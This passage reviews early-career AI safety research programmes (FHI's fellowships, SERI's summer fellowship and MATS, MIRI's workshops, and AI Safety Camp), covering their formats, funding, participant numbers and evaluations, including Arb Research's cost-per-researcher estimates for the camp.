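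FHI tried to measure the programme's effect by tracking where scholars went next, asking them what they would have done otherwise, and comparing them with some people who had narrowly missed joining. The comparison is the most useful of these because people who almost joined were probably similar to those who did, which reduces the selection effect. Cotton-Barratt did not plan to publish the results because so few people had been through the programme that he worried about their privacy. With only 19 scholars, the comparison could have detected only a very large effect.

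He had also started the programme without writing down how it was supposed to do good. He was fairly sure that something like it would be valuable, and meant to find out what by trying it. He worried that a written account would be cruder than his actual thinking and would mislead people who relied on it. Leaving it unwritten is reasonable for an experiment, but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the programme worked.

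### The summer fellowship before FHI took it over

CEA ran the summer research fellowship until 2019. Eleven of about 90 applicants took part that year. One of them, Jaime Sevilla, was finishing a degree in mathematics and computer science when he applied. He sent a CV and a research proposal and had a 20-minute interview. Once he arrived, he was free to work on something other than his proposal.

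Sevilla (2019), in *My experience on a summer research programme*, describes checking in with his mentor for ten minutes a day. He co-wrote a paper on what quantum computing might mean for AI alignment and listed about 80 ideas for future research. He also applied for seven jobs and grants, and won a grant to continue one of his projects. He thought his approach was unusual, since most other participants went deeply into one topic and some produced nothing in writing.

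Two readers of his post were less enthusiastic. Siebe Rozendal thought that internships outside effective altruism might offer better training and supervision, as well as contacts that the movement lacked. Denise Melchin worried that students would overestimate how much the fellowship could help their careers, since as far as she knew it was unpaid and did not normally lead to a job.

Max Daniel, who had directed the 2019 fellowship with Hadshar, replied that the programme had paid nearly all of that year's fellows and did not aim to recruit anyone. One fellow had used the summer to decide against taking a job at an effective altruism organisation, and Daniel counted this among the programme's most valuable results. He agreed that people in the movement overrated such jobs. As a fellow in 2018, he had often felt lonely and had wanted more supervision on one of his projects, so in 2019 he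 and Hadshar gave every fellow a mentor.

Asked to compare the summer with what they would otherwise have done, ten of the eleven fellows rated it 9 or 10 out of 10. But ten said their savings had stayed level or fallen, and Daniel concluded that the fellowship was much less accessible to people with little money than he would have liked.

### The 2020 fellowship

CEA wanted to stop running the fellowship, and FHI took it on. The plan was to bring six to twelve people to Oxford for six weeks. FHI ran it online because of the pandemic and cut the stipend to £750, with more for anyone who could not take part otherwise, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Summer Research Fellowship*. The stipend was far less than CHAI later paid its remote interns.

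Working online let FHI take far more people. Hadshar and Eliana Lorch, a research scholar, ran the programme. *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* is the organisers' account of it. About 300 people applied, some 50 had interviews, and 27 took part, ranging from undergraduates to postdocs. Thirteen worked on AI governance (the policies and institutions that shape how AI develops) and only three on technical AI safety. Another five worked on macrostrategy, four on biosecurity and two on other policy questions.

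Mentors were easier to find than the organisers had expected. Eighteen volunteers from FHI, OpenAI, MIRI and elsewhere mentored 24 of the fellows, usually in a weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes, and at least ten more would probably have agreed if a fellow had been working on the right topic. The field was short of supervisors, but some researchers who could not take on a doctoral student could manage an hour a week for six weeks.

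Eight fellows would have liked a mentor who knew more about their subject. Most still rated their mentors very highly, and the organisers decided that subject expertise was helpful but not essential. Daniel had found in 2019 that mentors who knew the subject were a much safer choice. The difference may be small over six weeks, because a beginner needs encouragement and introductions at least as much as expert criticism, but the scholars who stayed for two years had more time to notice a lack of expert criticism.

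Fellows rated the programme 8.6 out of 10 on average, compared with what they would have done otherwise. The median fellow already knew five people with more experience in the field they would feel comfortable asking for advice, and gained six more. One fellow got a paid research job with their mentor, and another won two grants. Two decided that research careers suited them less than they had thought, which can also be useful.

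Fifteen of the 27 reported some difficulty with their mental health, and the organisers considered three of these cases significant. Four fellows said the fellowship had contributed, and two of them blamed open-ended commitments and unclear paths to success, much as the research scholars did. But 13 fellows said the programme had supported them, mostly through one-to-one conversations. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the fellowship, since it took place online in the first summer of the pandemic.

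The organisers concluded that the fellowship was "pretty clearly net positive" but not clearly an outstanding success. They could point to proportionally fewer clear successes than at the end of the 2019 fellowship. They suggested that each fellow might have received less attention in a larger group, that working online might have made the programme less valuable, or that 2019 had been lucky. They also admitted that they had not tried hard enough to draw out negative feedback, so their evaluation probably leans positive.

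The organisers, mentors, administrators and other FHI researchers spent an estimated 700 to 760 hours on the fellowship. That is about 27 hours for each fellow, which seems a small amount of time if even a few of them later did better work because of it. The organisers thought most of the benefits would take longer to appear, and they intended to survey the fellows again after six months and possibly after two years. FHI did not open the fellowship for applications in 2021.

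## The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and its summer fellowship

SERI grew out of an undergraduate course, and students did much of the work of starting it. From summer 2020, it paid people to spend ten weeks on a research project they had proposed. AI was an option, but climate change was the most popular subject among the first applicants.

### The course on human extinction

In summer 2017 Stephen Luby emailed Paul Edwards, whom he had never met, and asked whether he would like to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Stanford had just hired Edwards, who was still living in Michigan. Edwards accepted within half an hour, by his own account in The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). They first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in spring 2019, and about 100 students took it the following year.

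The course covered climate change and other environmental damage, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, and AI with goals that conflict with people's. Each student researched one possible threat to humanity's existence. The first assignment was to describe the threat, and the next was to work out how to reduce it.

Stanford required every first-year student to take a course from its Thinking Matters programme, and this course was one of the options. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who led the university's effective altruism group, told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that he believed it had drawn the highest enrolment of any Thinking Matters course for at least two years. Because of the requirement, the course probably reached some students who had never thought about extinction and would not have gone to a meeting about it. As first-years, they also had several summers left to try research.

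Luby and Edwards defined their subject narrowly, and even in spring 2020 they did not treat COVID-19 as a global catastrophic risk. Besides extinction, Luby had in mind disasters that would destroy all scientific knowledge and art and leave people largely illiterate, with no hope of recovery. SERI later judged research proposals by a similar standard.

Edwards had expected students who worried about AI to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. According to the Anchorage Daily News article *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), he found that some were more concerned that AI might become as intelligent as people and destroy humanity.

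### How SERI started without new professorships

Jeyapragasan took over the effective altruism group in September 2019, while he was a master's student. A grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism paid him to work on it for 20 hours a week, and he took this instead of a teaching assistantship.

In December 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $250,000 to Stanford. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* records that Luby and Edwards planned to use it for student research and a speaker series, so they had money for a programme five months before SERI existed. Luby recalled that someone from effective altruism, perhaps Jeyapragasan, had approached them after the course became popular, and that Open Philanthropy had approached him too. The Stanford Daily later clarified that Jeyapragasan had not put Luby and Edwards in touch with Open Philanthropy.

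SERI launched on 15 May 2020 under Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Its partners were the university's Science, Technology and Society programme, Stanford Global Health, the local effective altruism community, and the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a research centre that came to host SERI. By June, SERI had about 20 undergraduate members, including former students of the course and people from the effective altruism group.

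Luby was already a professor in the medical school, so the initiative did not require Stanford to appoint one, which can take years and may commit a university to a salary for decades. The existing course brought in interested undergraduates, Jeyapragasan's group supplied organisers, and Open Philanthropy paid for stipends. The student group would have struggled to hire staff through the university or put a course on the timetable without the two academics, who had other duties and would have struggled to run a summer programme by themselves.

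Both the students and the professors can claim to have founded SERI. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* page credits Jeyapragasan and other members of the student group with founding it. Founders Pledge's 2021 donor recommendation, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, traces it to Luby and Edwards's course.

The arrangement was quick to set up but not very secure. Edwards had no tenured post, and grants and gifts supported his work. Founders Pledge suggested that donors give $100,000 a year towards his salary. In 2022 Jeyapragasan was SERI's only full-time employee. Students did most of the organising, so SERI had to keep replacing them as they graduated.

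SERI was also short of supervisors. It had just two directors, whereas CHAI could draw on its own professors and PhD students. SERI had to find mentors elsewhere, which is probably why it asked students to help look for them.

### The first fellowship, summer 2020

Jeyapragasan said that one of the main reasons for the fellowship was a lack of practical next steps for students interested in existential risk. A student who wanted to become a software engineer could find internships and standard advice on how to prepare, but a student who wanted to work on existential risk could find very little of either. He hoped a summer of research would let people try the work, meet others with the same interests, and get advice from someone more experienced. He had spent three summers on research himself before realising it was not right for him.

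SERI planned to fund 10 to 20 projects by Stanford undergraduates, with a stipend of $7,500 for each. The programme ran online from 22 June to 28 August, so the stipend came to $750 a week, far more than FHI paid its online fellows that summer.

The Stanford Daily published two accounts of how students got a mentor. On 20 May it reported that applicants had to find one and write a project proposal. On 1 June it reported that applicants proposed risks to investigate and the programme matched them with mentors experienced in those fields. Perhaps the organisers helped applicants who could not find a mentor, in which case a student with no faculty contacts had a better chance than the first account implies.

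Jeyapragasan received scores of detailed applications and was impressed by them. According to the newspaper, funding every proposal would have cost millions of dollars. This is hard to reconcile with the stipend, since even $2 million would have paid for more than 260 students. Either there were far more applications than "scores" suggests, or the newspaper's figure was loose.

Climate change was the most common topic among the proposals. The newspaper's other examples were nuclear policy and bioengineering, and none was about AI. At least one fellow probably did work on AI, because Founders Pledge lists among SERI's past projects a study of the nuclear hotline and a forecast of AI "takeoff" speeds, meaning how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Even so, AI seems to have played a small part in the first summer.

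Students may have known more about climate change, which Edwards had studied for 30 years. They would also have found a climate mentor more easily, because many Stanford professors work on climate but few worked on AI safety. As late as 2023, Gabriel Mukobi, who had helped organise an AI safety group for Stanford students, thought the university lagged behind Berkeley, where younger faculty were doing research on alignment.

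### What SERI wanted in a proposal

After the first summer SERI wrote a guide for applicants, Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI’s Summer Research Program*. It asked for a proposal of under 500 words with four parts:

- a research question
- a method for answering it
- an argument that the project would help reduce the risk of a global or existential catastrophe
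- the applicant's main doubts about the proposal

SERI rejected many applications because they did not make a convincing case on the third point. A project on climate change or pandemics also had to help prevent the worst outcomes, if only very slightly. For example, SERI said that a study of how climate change affects health in California would be outside its scope, but a study of what climate models imply about the worst results of solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it) would be within it.

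Applicants also had to think about who would use their findings and how the findings would reach them. SERI did not want broad surveys of subjects that already had experts, and it warned that ten weeks was too short to work out how humanity should govern AI.

SERI thought that working out which government policies would best reduce the risk of pandemics was too large a project for a summer. A student interested in this question might narrow it to the checks that companies could run on orders for synthetic DNA, read the existing work on them, and propose a specification for a better screening system. One of SERI's examples of a good proposal was similar. The student could write this up by August and say who might use it.

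Many undergraduates have never had to narrow a question like this, so SERI offered office hours where they could discuss their ideas before applying. The guide also pointed them to reading from FHI, CHAI and other organisations. Rejected applicants may still have learned something from the exercise, and it cost SERI much less than a stipend.

### Numbers and topics in 2020 and 2021

The only indication of the first cohort's size is the plan for 10 to 20 projects. The Stanford Daily's articles came out before the fellowship began, and neither Founders Pledge nor the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risks, gave a figure when they wrote about SERI in 2021. SERI's website has an archive of featured projects from 2020, but such lists usually leave some projects out.

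In 2021 SERI opened the fellowship to applicants worldwide and again ran it online. FHI did not run its own summer fellowship that year, and its researchers helped with SERI's.

The best evidence for the size of the second cohort is its stipend funding. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for stipends in May 2021. That would have paid for 28 fellows at the 2020 rate, about as many as FHI had taken the year before. But SERI may have changed the stipend, and it had other money it could spend on fellowships, including a two-year grant from January 2021, listed in Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Jeyapragasan described the 2021 programme as one of the largest of its kind, which is consistent with a cohort of about this size.

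Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* lists nine featured projects:

| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| AI | Inferring the goals of several agents from imperfect behaviour; learning to give advice from users' feedback; how China makes AI policy |
| Technology races | Treaties that enforce themselves |
| Disease and biotechnology | A global outbreak of a bird flu that spreads between people; the safety and security of engineered communities of microbes |
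| Nuclear war | Nationalism, media and public opinion in India |
| Loss of sunlight | Balanced diets for a world where crops suddenly get much less sun |
| Environment | New kinds of ecosystem and how to manage them |

Three of the nine were about AI, or four if the treaties were meant mainly for AI developers. Only the one on ecosystems was mainly about the environment. By comparison, more than half of FHI's summer fellows in 2020 had worked on AI.

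AI seems to have become more prominent after the first summer, but the evidence for this is a comparison of a newspaper's impression of the 2020 applications with a selection of finished projects from 2021. If the change was real, the most likely cause is that SERI now had applicants from outside Stanford and mentors from FHI. The stricter rule about worst-case scenarios may also have discouraged applicants interested in ordinary climate research.

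There is much less evidence about what SERI's fellows produced than about the work of CHAI's interns. CHAI named its interns and listed its publications, so most of the 2020 interns can be matched to a paper. SERI's featured projects are mostly just titles, so a paper on self-enforcing treaties, for example, might be a substantial piece of game theory or a short essay.

Ozzie Gooen, one of the grantmakers behind Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), expected SERI's fellowship to turn out much like FHI's, which he thought quite good. Writing mainly about a similar programme in Switzerland, he said that summer research projects often did not seem directly useful to him, although they hinted at more useful work later. On this view, the fellows' later careers matter more than their papers. Founders Pledge warned that these careers would be hard to judge, since an undergraduate may take years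 to reach an influential post and SERI would be only one of many influences along the way.

### Proposing a project or joining a mentor's

SERI's fellows had to work out a question before they started, whereas most CHAI interns began with no project in mind and joined one that a mentor already had. Choosing a question gave the fellows practice at deciding what to do when there are very many possibilities, the skill Owen Cotton-Barratt considered scarcest. They could also take up subjects that no research group at Stanford was working on, such as how to feed people after a sudden loss of sunlight.

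The main danger was choosing a bad research question. A student who discovers in the fifth week that someone has already answered the question has lost half the summer. A mentor with their own project has probably checked for this in advance, and can give the intern working code and a list of experiments to run. Eric Michaud's paper on learned rewards came out in the same year as his CHAI internship, which might not have happened if he had spent the first month looking for a question.

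Mentors also have more reason to finish work they started themselves. CHAI's conference papers often took more than a year, and the mentors were co-authors. A professor advising a student on the student's own idea can meet them once a week, offer sensible comments and stop in August without losing anything, so a good project might never become a paper.

By contrast, an intern on a mentor's project may do the work well but still be unable to explain why it was worth doing or how they would choose the next question. CHAI could also turn away a strong applicant whose interests did not fit any mentor's project that year, whereas at SERI the same person could have proposed their own.

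Making students find their own mentors favours those who already know professors or are comfortable writing to strangers. A first-year who has taken one large course on extinction may not know a suitable mentor. Mentor matching and office hours would have reduced this advantage, though probably not removed it.

Spending ten weeks on their own question is a fair way for students who are unsure about research to find out whether they like it. Someone who has already settled on technical AI safety would probably learn more from joining an experienced researcher's project.

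### The alignment scholars programme

SERI used the mentor-led model when it set up a programme just for AI alignment, ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS). It ran a six-week trial in autumn 2021 (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, December 2021). Open Philanthropy described MATS as a two-month programme in which students researched alignment problems under a mentor. The second round was held in Berkeley in summer 2022. Applicants answered questions specific to each mentor, and the mentors included Hubinger, John Wentworth and Stuart Armstrong, according to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022). MATS was still a SERI collaboration that November, when Open Philanthropy recommended about $2 million for it through BERI (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars*). It had become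 independent by summer 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled online reference work.

### Conferences and AI teaching at Stanford

SERI held its first online conference on 17 and 18 April 2021. The speakers included Stuart Russell of CHAI and Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO who had negotiated a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Jeyapragasan said the conference did much to inspire the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, a similar body in England. The online format also made it easy for people far from Stanford or Oxford to meet researchers.

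The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) held further conferences or symposia in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, which are listed alongside its *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference*. SERI kept its broad subject after MATS left. Its 2025 symposium covered AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear threats, and how risks and the policies meant to reduce them affect one another.

Meanwhile, students built up their own AI safety teaching. Mukobi announced the Stanford AI Alignment group in summer 2022, and within a year about 100 students had completed its discussion courses. Luby reordered his lessons on AI to make the near-term risks clearer. Edwards still thought in 2023 that climate change was a bigger threat than AI escaping human control, but the release of ChatGPT and other models had convinced him that AI safety deserved some attention. He said a new postdoctoral fellow would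 soon teach alignment in the computer science department, as a regular class without student teachers.

### The fellowship in 2026

In 2022 the fellowship took place in Berkeley, with a remote version for people from abroad. By 2025 it was open only to Stanford students again, according to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*.

For summer 2026, CISAC offered an $8,000 stipend for ten weeks of full-time research on campus. This was $500 more than in 2020 but worth less after inflation. Undergraduates and master's students could apply, and the listing showed 164 active applications after the March deadline.

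Fellows have a desk in Encina Hall, CISAC's building, and attend small weekly seminars. A faculty member, postdoc or industry expert advises each fellow weekly and helps design the project. At the end, fellows present their work and produce a poster, which is a more realistic target for ten weeks than a published paper.

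## Independent workshops: AI Safety Camp and the MIRI programmes

Outside the universities, newcomers to AI safety had three main options in these years. MIRI, the Berkeley nonprofit, ran a summer programme of two to three weeks and, from 2018, workshops of less than five days. Volunteers ran AI Safety Camp, whose team projects lasted weeks or months.

MIRI used its events partly to find staff. AI Safety Camp had no jobs to offer and mainly let people find out whether research suited them. The number of people hired is therefore a fair measure of MIRI's workshops but not of the camp.

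### The MIRI Summer Fellows Program

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for clearer thinking, ran the first programme for MIRI in July 2015. It was free and lasted three weeks. The organisers came up with the idea at short notice and decided to go ahead only if they could find at least 14 good participants.

The 2016 programme took 16 days and had 14 participants, who ranged from undergraduates to startup founders and assistant professors. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), it had four stages:

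- A four-day CFAR retreat, followed by a rest day.
- A two-day course on MIRI's research.
- Three days of joint work on research topics, followed by another day off.
- Three days of other activities, such as forecasting practice, individual conversations with MIRI researchers and planning future collaborations.

Participants spent three days on research, less than they spent on the retreat. That was too little time to expect a paper, and MIRI mainly aimed to improve participants' problem-solving and give them a crash course in its projects.

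According to MIRI (2018), 50 people applied for 20 places in 2017, and more than 170 applied for 30 in 2018. The acceptance rate fell from 40% to under 18%, still well above the 4 to 6% at FHI's Research Scholars Programme. The 2018 programme ended with a "blogathon", in which participants wrote up their ideas. One post argued that an AI system that learns values by watching people cannot learn any that people have yet to work out for themselves. Participants can realistically finish a blog post in such a short programme, and they can show it to possible employers.

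CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) announced a programme in Bodega Bay, California, from 9 to 24 August 2019, with free food and lodging. MIRI and CFAR interviewed the finalists in April. Participants had to stay on site without major distractions, which must have excluded many people with jobs or young children. Thirty-one people came. They attempted research, practised blogging and heard from Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch about their research agendas, according to CFAR's *August Newsletter*. They also practised "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a belief that would change both their minds if it turned out to be wrong.

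MIRI hired one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 programme. The full-time hire was probably Scott Garrabrant, whom MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) described as one of the most impressive attendees. He later led MIRI's research on the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents. Garrabrant was already finishing a mathematics PhD when MIRI announced that he would join, so the programme may have introduced him to MIRI but can't account for much of his ability.

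MIRI also hosted nine research interns in 2018, for an average of about two and a half months. The six who came in the summer attended the fellows programme, and MIRI's interns also had a joint research workshop with CHAI's. Many of the summer interns worked on "tiling", the problem of how an AI system could trust a successor it builds. Evan Hubinger, who later mentored in SERI's alignment scholars programme, was a MIRI intern before he joined its research staff in 2019.

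### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

By 2018 MIRI had begun research that involved building software, and it wanted to add ten research staff within two years. It was looking for people as capable as a very good Google programmer, but did not require a PhD or research experience (MIRI, 2018). Many such people already had well-paid jobs and knew little about AI safety. MIRI and CFAR designed the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops to meet them, and held the first in February 2018, another seven that year and eight in 2019.

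Each workshop lasted four and a half days and MIRI paid all expenses, according to MIRI (2019). Invitations went first to possible recruits with strong engineering backgrounds, but anyone could write and ask for one. Around 15 to 20 people attended each workshop. Roughly half the curriculum covered techniques for clearer thinking, and the rest covered the alignment problem (CFAR, 2019).

### A participant's account of the workshop as a job interview

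In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, describes attending one of these workshops in the hope of getting an internship at MIRI. He had already taken an online programming quiz, spoken with a MIRI researcher in two one-hour calls and spent 14 hours on a programming task. MIRI paid him for the task, and two hours' pay was more than a French PhD student earned in a day.

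Sessions at the workshop lasted about 70 minutes, with 20-minute breaks. The staff split participants into small groups and repeated each session until everybody had attended it. In some sessions participants learned a thinking technique and tried it on a problem of their own. In others, known as "circles", they tried to notice what they were feeling and put it into words.

In one of the talks on AI, Buck Shlegeris compared the computing power of modern machines with that of animal brains to suggest that computers might soon be able to simulate a human brain or even the whole of evolution. He then asked what was wrong with the argument. Arthur thought it ignored how much deliberate work any program needs before it runs, but he kept most of this to himself, partly because he doubted that saying it would help him get the internship.

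The staff encouraged participants to talk openly about their feelings and problems. This was difficult for Arthur all week, because his main problem was that he needed a job, and the people helping him with it might also have a say in whether he got one. A staff member told him not to think of the workshop as an interview. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris, who was also MIRI's recruiter, turned him down. Arthur had appreciated the trip, but he still did not know what MIRI would have asked him to do or what anyone could do in practice about AI safety.

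Shlegeris replied that the workshop had indeed decided the matter. He had guessed beforehand that Arthur did not know enough about AI safety to fit in immediately, but thought he was capable enough to be worth the risk. He agreed that the situation was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. Anna Salamon of CFAR said the workshops were only partly for recruiting, and she hoped people would go on to various careers in AI safety.

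MIRI probably learned more about a candidate's interest in its unusual subject over several days together than it would have in an ordinary interview. But candidates who hid their doubts, as Arthur sometimes did, made the workshop less useful to MIRI and to themselves.

### How many people MIRI hired through its workshops

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that one participant from that year's eight workshops had joined full-time, four had become interns, and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. The full-time hire was Ben Weinstein-Raun, previously a software engineer at a self-driving car company.

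According to CFAR, MIRI hired six workshop graduates in the two years to the end of 2019. MIRI added eight research staff in that period and expected a ninth in February 2020, so the workshops probably supplied most of its new researchers. MIRI said its hires and job trials typically came from the workshops.

Twelve graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR believed that the workshops had played a real part in nine cases. Three of the 12 had since left, including two who had been interns. Sixteen workshops of 15 to 20 people would have had 240 to 320 participants, so about 2% had joined MIRI and 4 to 5% had taken a technical safety job or internship. Others may have followed later, since CFAR had often seen effects appear a couple of years after a programme.

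CFAR also counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop, and CFAR thought workshops had helped cause at least 15 of their careers. The attendance figure is weak evidence of influence, because in such a small field many people would have attended after already deciding to work on AI safety. The figure of 15 is more relevant, but it depends on CFAR's own judgement, and CFAR admitted that neither it nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened otherwise.

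It is also hard to tell how much the new staff achieved, because MIRI had decided to keep its research private by default and outsiders could not read most of it.

The workshops stopped during the pandemic. MIRI then ended the research programmes it had been recruiting for, so it had no reason to sponsor the workshops in their old form. For early 2026, its Technical Governance Team planned a longer programme in a different subject, an eight-week, mostly remote research fellowship with a stipend of $1,200 a week. According to MIRI's *Announcing*, one of the main goals was again to find people to hire full-time.

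### How AI Safety Camp worked

The camp began as a way for people who were unsure about research to try it without spending years on a master's degree or a PhD. *AI Safety Research Camp*, the original proposal, called for about 20 researchers in teams of three to five. The volunteer organisers planned a small trial in Gran Canaria in April 2018 and a larger camp that summer, but 32 people had applied by February. One alumnus recalled that the organisers accepted about 80% of applicants in 2018, and thought this was possible because few unserious people had heard of AI safety.

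The second camp began with seven weeks of preparation in online study groups, followed by ten days together in Prague in October 2018. AI Safety Camp (2018) was free to attend. Each team worked on a tightly defined project and aimed to produce a research paper, a long blog post or a collection of code.

The fourth, fifth and sixth camps took place online, which let people take part alongside a job or degree. By 2022 a participant typically put in about a hundred hours. In interviews that year, participants said mentors usually gave only occasional advice and left most decisions to the team. Participants often valued what they learned about themselves more than what they learned about AI.

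The organisers later changed the format so that anyone with some research experience and a workable plan can apply to lead a project. The organisers help improve the plan, and the leader then chooses a team and works with them. This avoids the shortage of established supervisors that limited CHAI and SERI, but it also means that beginners may get little expert criticism.

### Arb Research's assessment

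The camp's organisers commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research, which published it in January 2024. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, who wrote it, set out to estimate how many AI safety researchers would not have joined the field without the camp. They thought this mattered more than the camp's own projects, which were short and mostly the work of beginners.

The evidence came from a survey of people from every camp, which 24 answered, and a search for later work by 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of those 101 people, 48 had published something on AI or AI safety.

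Twenty-one of the 101 had no such publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project or anything that grew out of it. The researchers then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. One was Fabien Roger, who had joined the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

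In the survey, four people called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had given them a nudge in a direction they were already taking. The results lead to very different estimates:

- 20.8%, if all 21 people who began publishing did so because of the camp.
- 16.7%, if the 24 people who answered the survey were typical.
- 7.9%, if only the eight plausible career changes count.
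- 1.6%, if the four people who called the camp pivotal were the only ones among all 249 participants.

Arb Research considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure and estimated with 70% confidence that a camp in the same format would turn 5 to 10% of participants into researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

Of the assessment's 20 respondents, 14 had listed the camp on later applications, and two of those thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job. Follow-on projects had raised about $600,000 from outside funders. By the organisers' own count, four alumni had become scholars at FHI and two had become interns at CHAI, so the camp sometimes prepared people for a university programme.

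### The cost of each new researcher

The organisers had proposed budgets of roughly $60,000 to $300,000 a year. The cheaper version paid two organisers for four months and gave participants nothing. The more expensive one paid three organisers for six months and included $185,000 in stipends. Arb Research assumed 100 participants a year and used this formula:

Cost per new researcher = annual budget ÷ (number of participants × share who become researchers because of the camp)

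If the camp spends $60,000 and 5% of participants become researchers, it produces five researchers at $12,000 each. If it spends $300,000 and 10% do, it produces ten at $30,000 each. These give the assessment's main estimate of $12,000 to $30,000. The table adds the other combinations and the results for higher and lower shares, calculated with the same formula and rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

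| Share who become researchers because of the camp | Budget of $60,000 | Budget of $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20.8% (all who began publishing) | $3,000 | $14,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 7.9% (plausible career changes) | $8,000 | $38,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% (lowest survey estimate) | $37,000 | $187,000 |

Arb Research's estimates run from $6,000 to $60,000. Its main estimate is narrower because it pairs the small budget with the low success rate and the large budget with the high one. That pairing would be right if stipends and extra staff doubled the camp's success rate, but nobody has tested whether they do.

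The cost per new researcher also depends on the number of participants. The fourth camp had 32, not counting project leaders, and the ninth had 130. At a budget of $60,000 and a success rate of 5%, a camp of 32 would spend about $37,500 on each new researcher, while a camp of 130 would spend about $9,200. Much of the camp's apparent cheapness therefore depends on its success rate not falling as it grows.

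The formula leaves out the participants' time. If 100 people each work for 100 hours, they put in 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to produce five to ten researchers. Participants would have spent some of that time learning about AI safety anyway, but those who decide against the field could have used it for something else.

Arb Research found that the Long-Term Future Fund paid an average of $53,000 a year to people building up their skills, and about $80,000 a year to fund a researcher. The camp looks cheap by comparison. But a new researcher also needs a salary, and if the same funders have to pay it, the camp adds to their costs. Whether the camp is a good use of money depends partly on whether the field is shorter of people or of funding. Holton guessed that it was shorter of people.

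### Weaknesses of the assessment

Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp. Yagudin co-wrote the assessment, which gives Leech as a typical example of the researchers who called the camp pivotal. The assessment states that the organisers commissioned it. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. These ties matter because Holton had to judge which careers the camp had plausibly changed, though they don't make the figures wrong.

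Only about 10% of participants answered the survey, and people with strong feelings about the camp were probably more likely to reply. The assessment also says in one place that four respondents called the camp pivotal, and in another that five did. With so few answers, that one extra person raises the estimate from 16.7% to 20.8%.

Tracking 101 people avoids low response but not the selection effect. Someone who spends a hundred hours on an AI safety project is already interested in the subject and may have been about to start research anyway. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would have helped, as FHI tried with its scholars.

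Arb Research did not try to measure research quality, so a first publication counts the same whether its result is important or minor. The method also misses people who work on safety without publishing, for instance in government, so it could underestimate the camp's effect as well as overestimate it.

### Objections to the camp and the organisers' replies

One reader objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to assess together. Holton replied that this was why he trusted the data on the fourth to sixth camps more, since they were all online and had a more consistent format. His estimate may therefore be a poor guide to the early camps in Gran Canaria and Prague, where people lived and worked together.

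Other critics compared the camp with MATS, which offers well-known mentors to a small number of carefully selected people. They thought the camp had weaker participants and less experienced leaders, and pointed out it could list only a few papers after several years. The organisers agreed that the average participant was less skilled, but said they had designed the camp that way. MATS had to turn away many people worth training, and others could not leave a job or a degree to attend full-time. Some participants had gone on to MATS, which suggests that the two can complement each other.

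The organisers replied that the list of papers covered only work done at the camp, and that alumni had published much more since. This is a good answer if the camp exists to bring people into the field, but the camp's success then depends on how much of that later work would have happened anyway. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that the sixth camp got him into the field and that no other programme he knew of could have replaced it. One participant in another edition regretted joining and said they could have learned more elsewhere.

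A critic also doubted that Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, could tell good research from bad. Ellen believes that nobody can make human-level or more advanced AI safe. His co-organiser, who still thought a technical solution was probably possible, replied that each of them chose projects for a separate part of the camp and that most projects were in hers. She rejected few proposals because she thought the solution might be something nobody had thought of yet. That gives unusual ideas a chance, but participants have to judge for themselves whether a project is worth three months.

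### AI Safety Camp in 2025 and 2026

AI Safety Camp's organisers ran the ninth edition in early 2024 as volunteers, with 130 participants and 26 projects, and warned that there would be no tenth without new funding. Donors then gave enough for a reduced version, which ran from January to April 2025. According to AI Safety Camp (2025), the camp's projects led to papers, further grants and some moves into full-time safety work.

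Ellen's fundraiser, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, had a goal of $300,000 and raised $45,115. That was just above the $40,000 he needed for 25 projects, but far short of enough to pay stipends. Even with about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, the budget was close to the lower figure in Arb Research's calculation.

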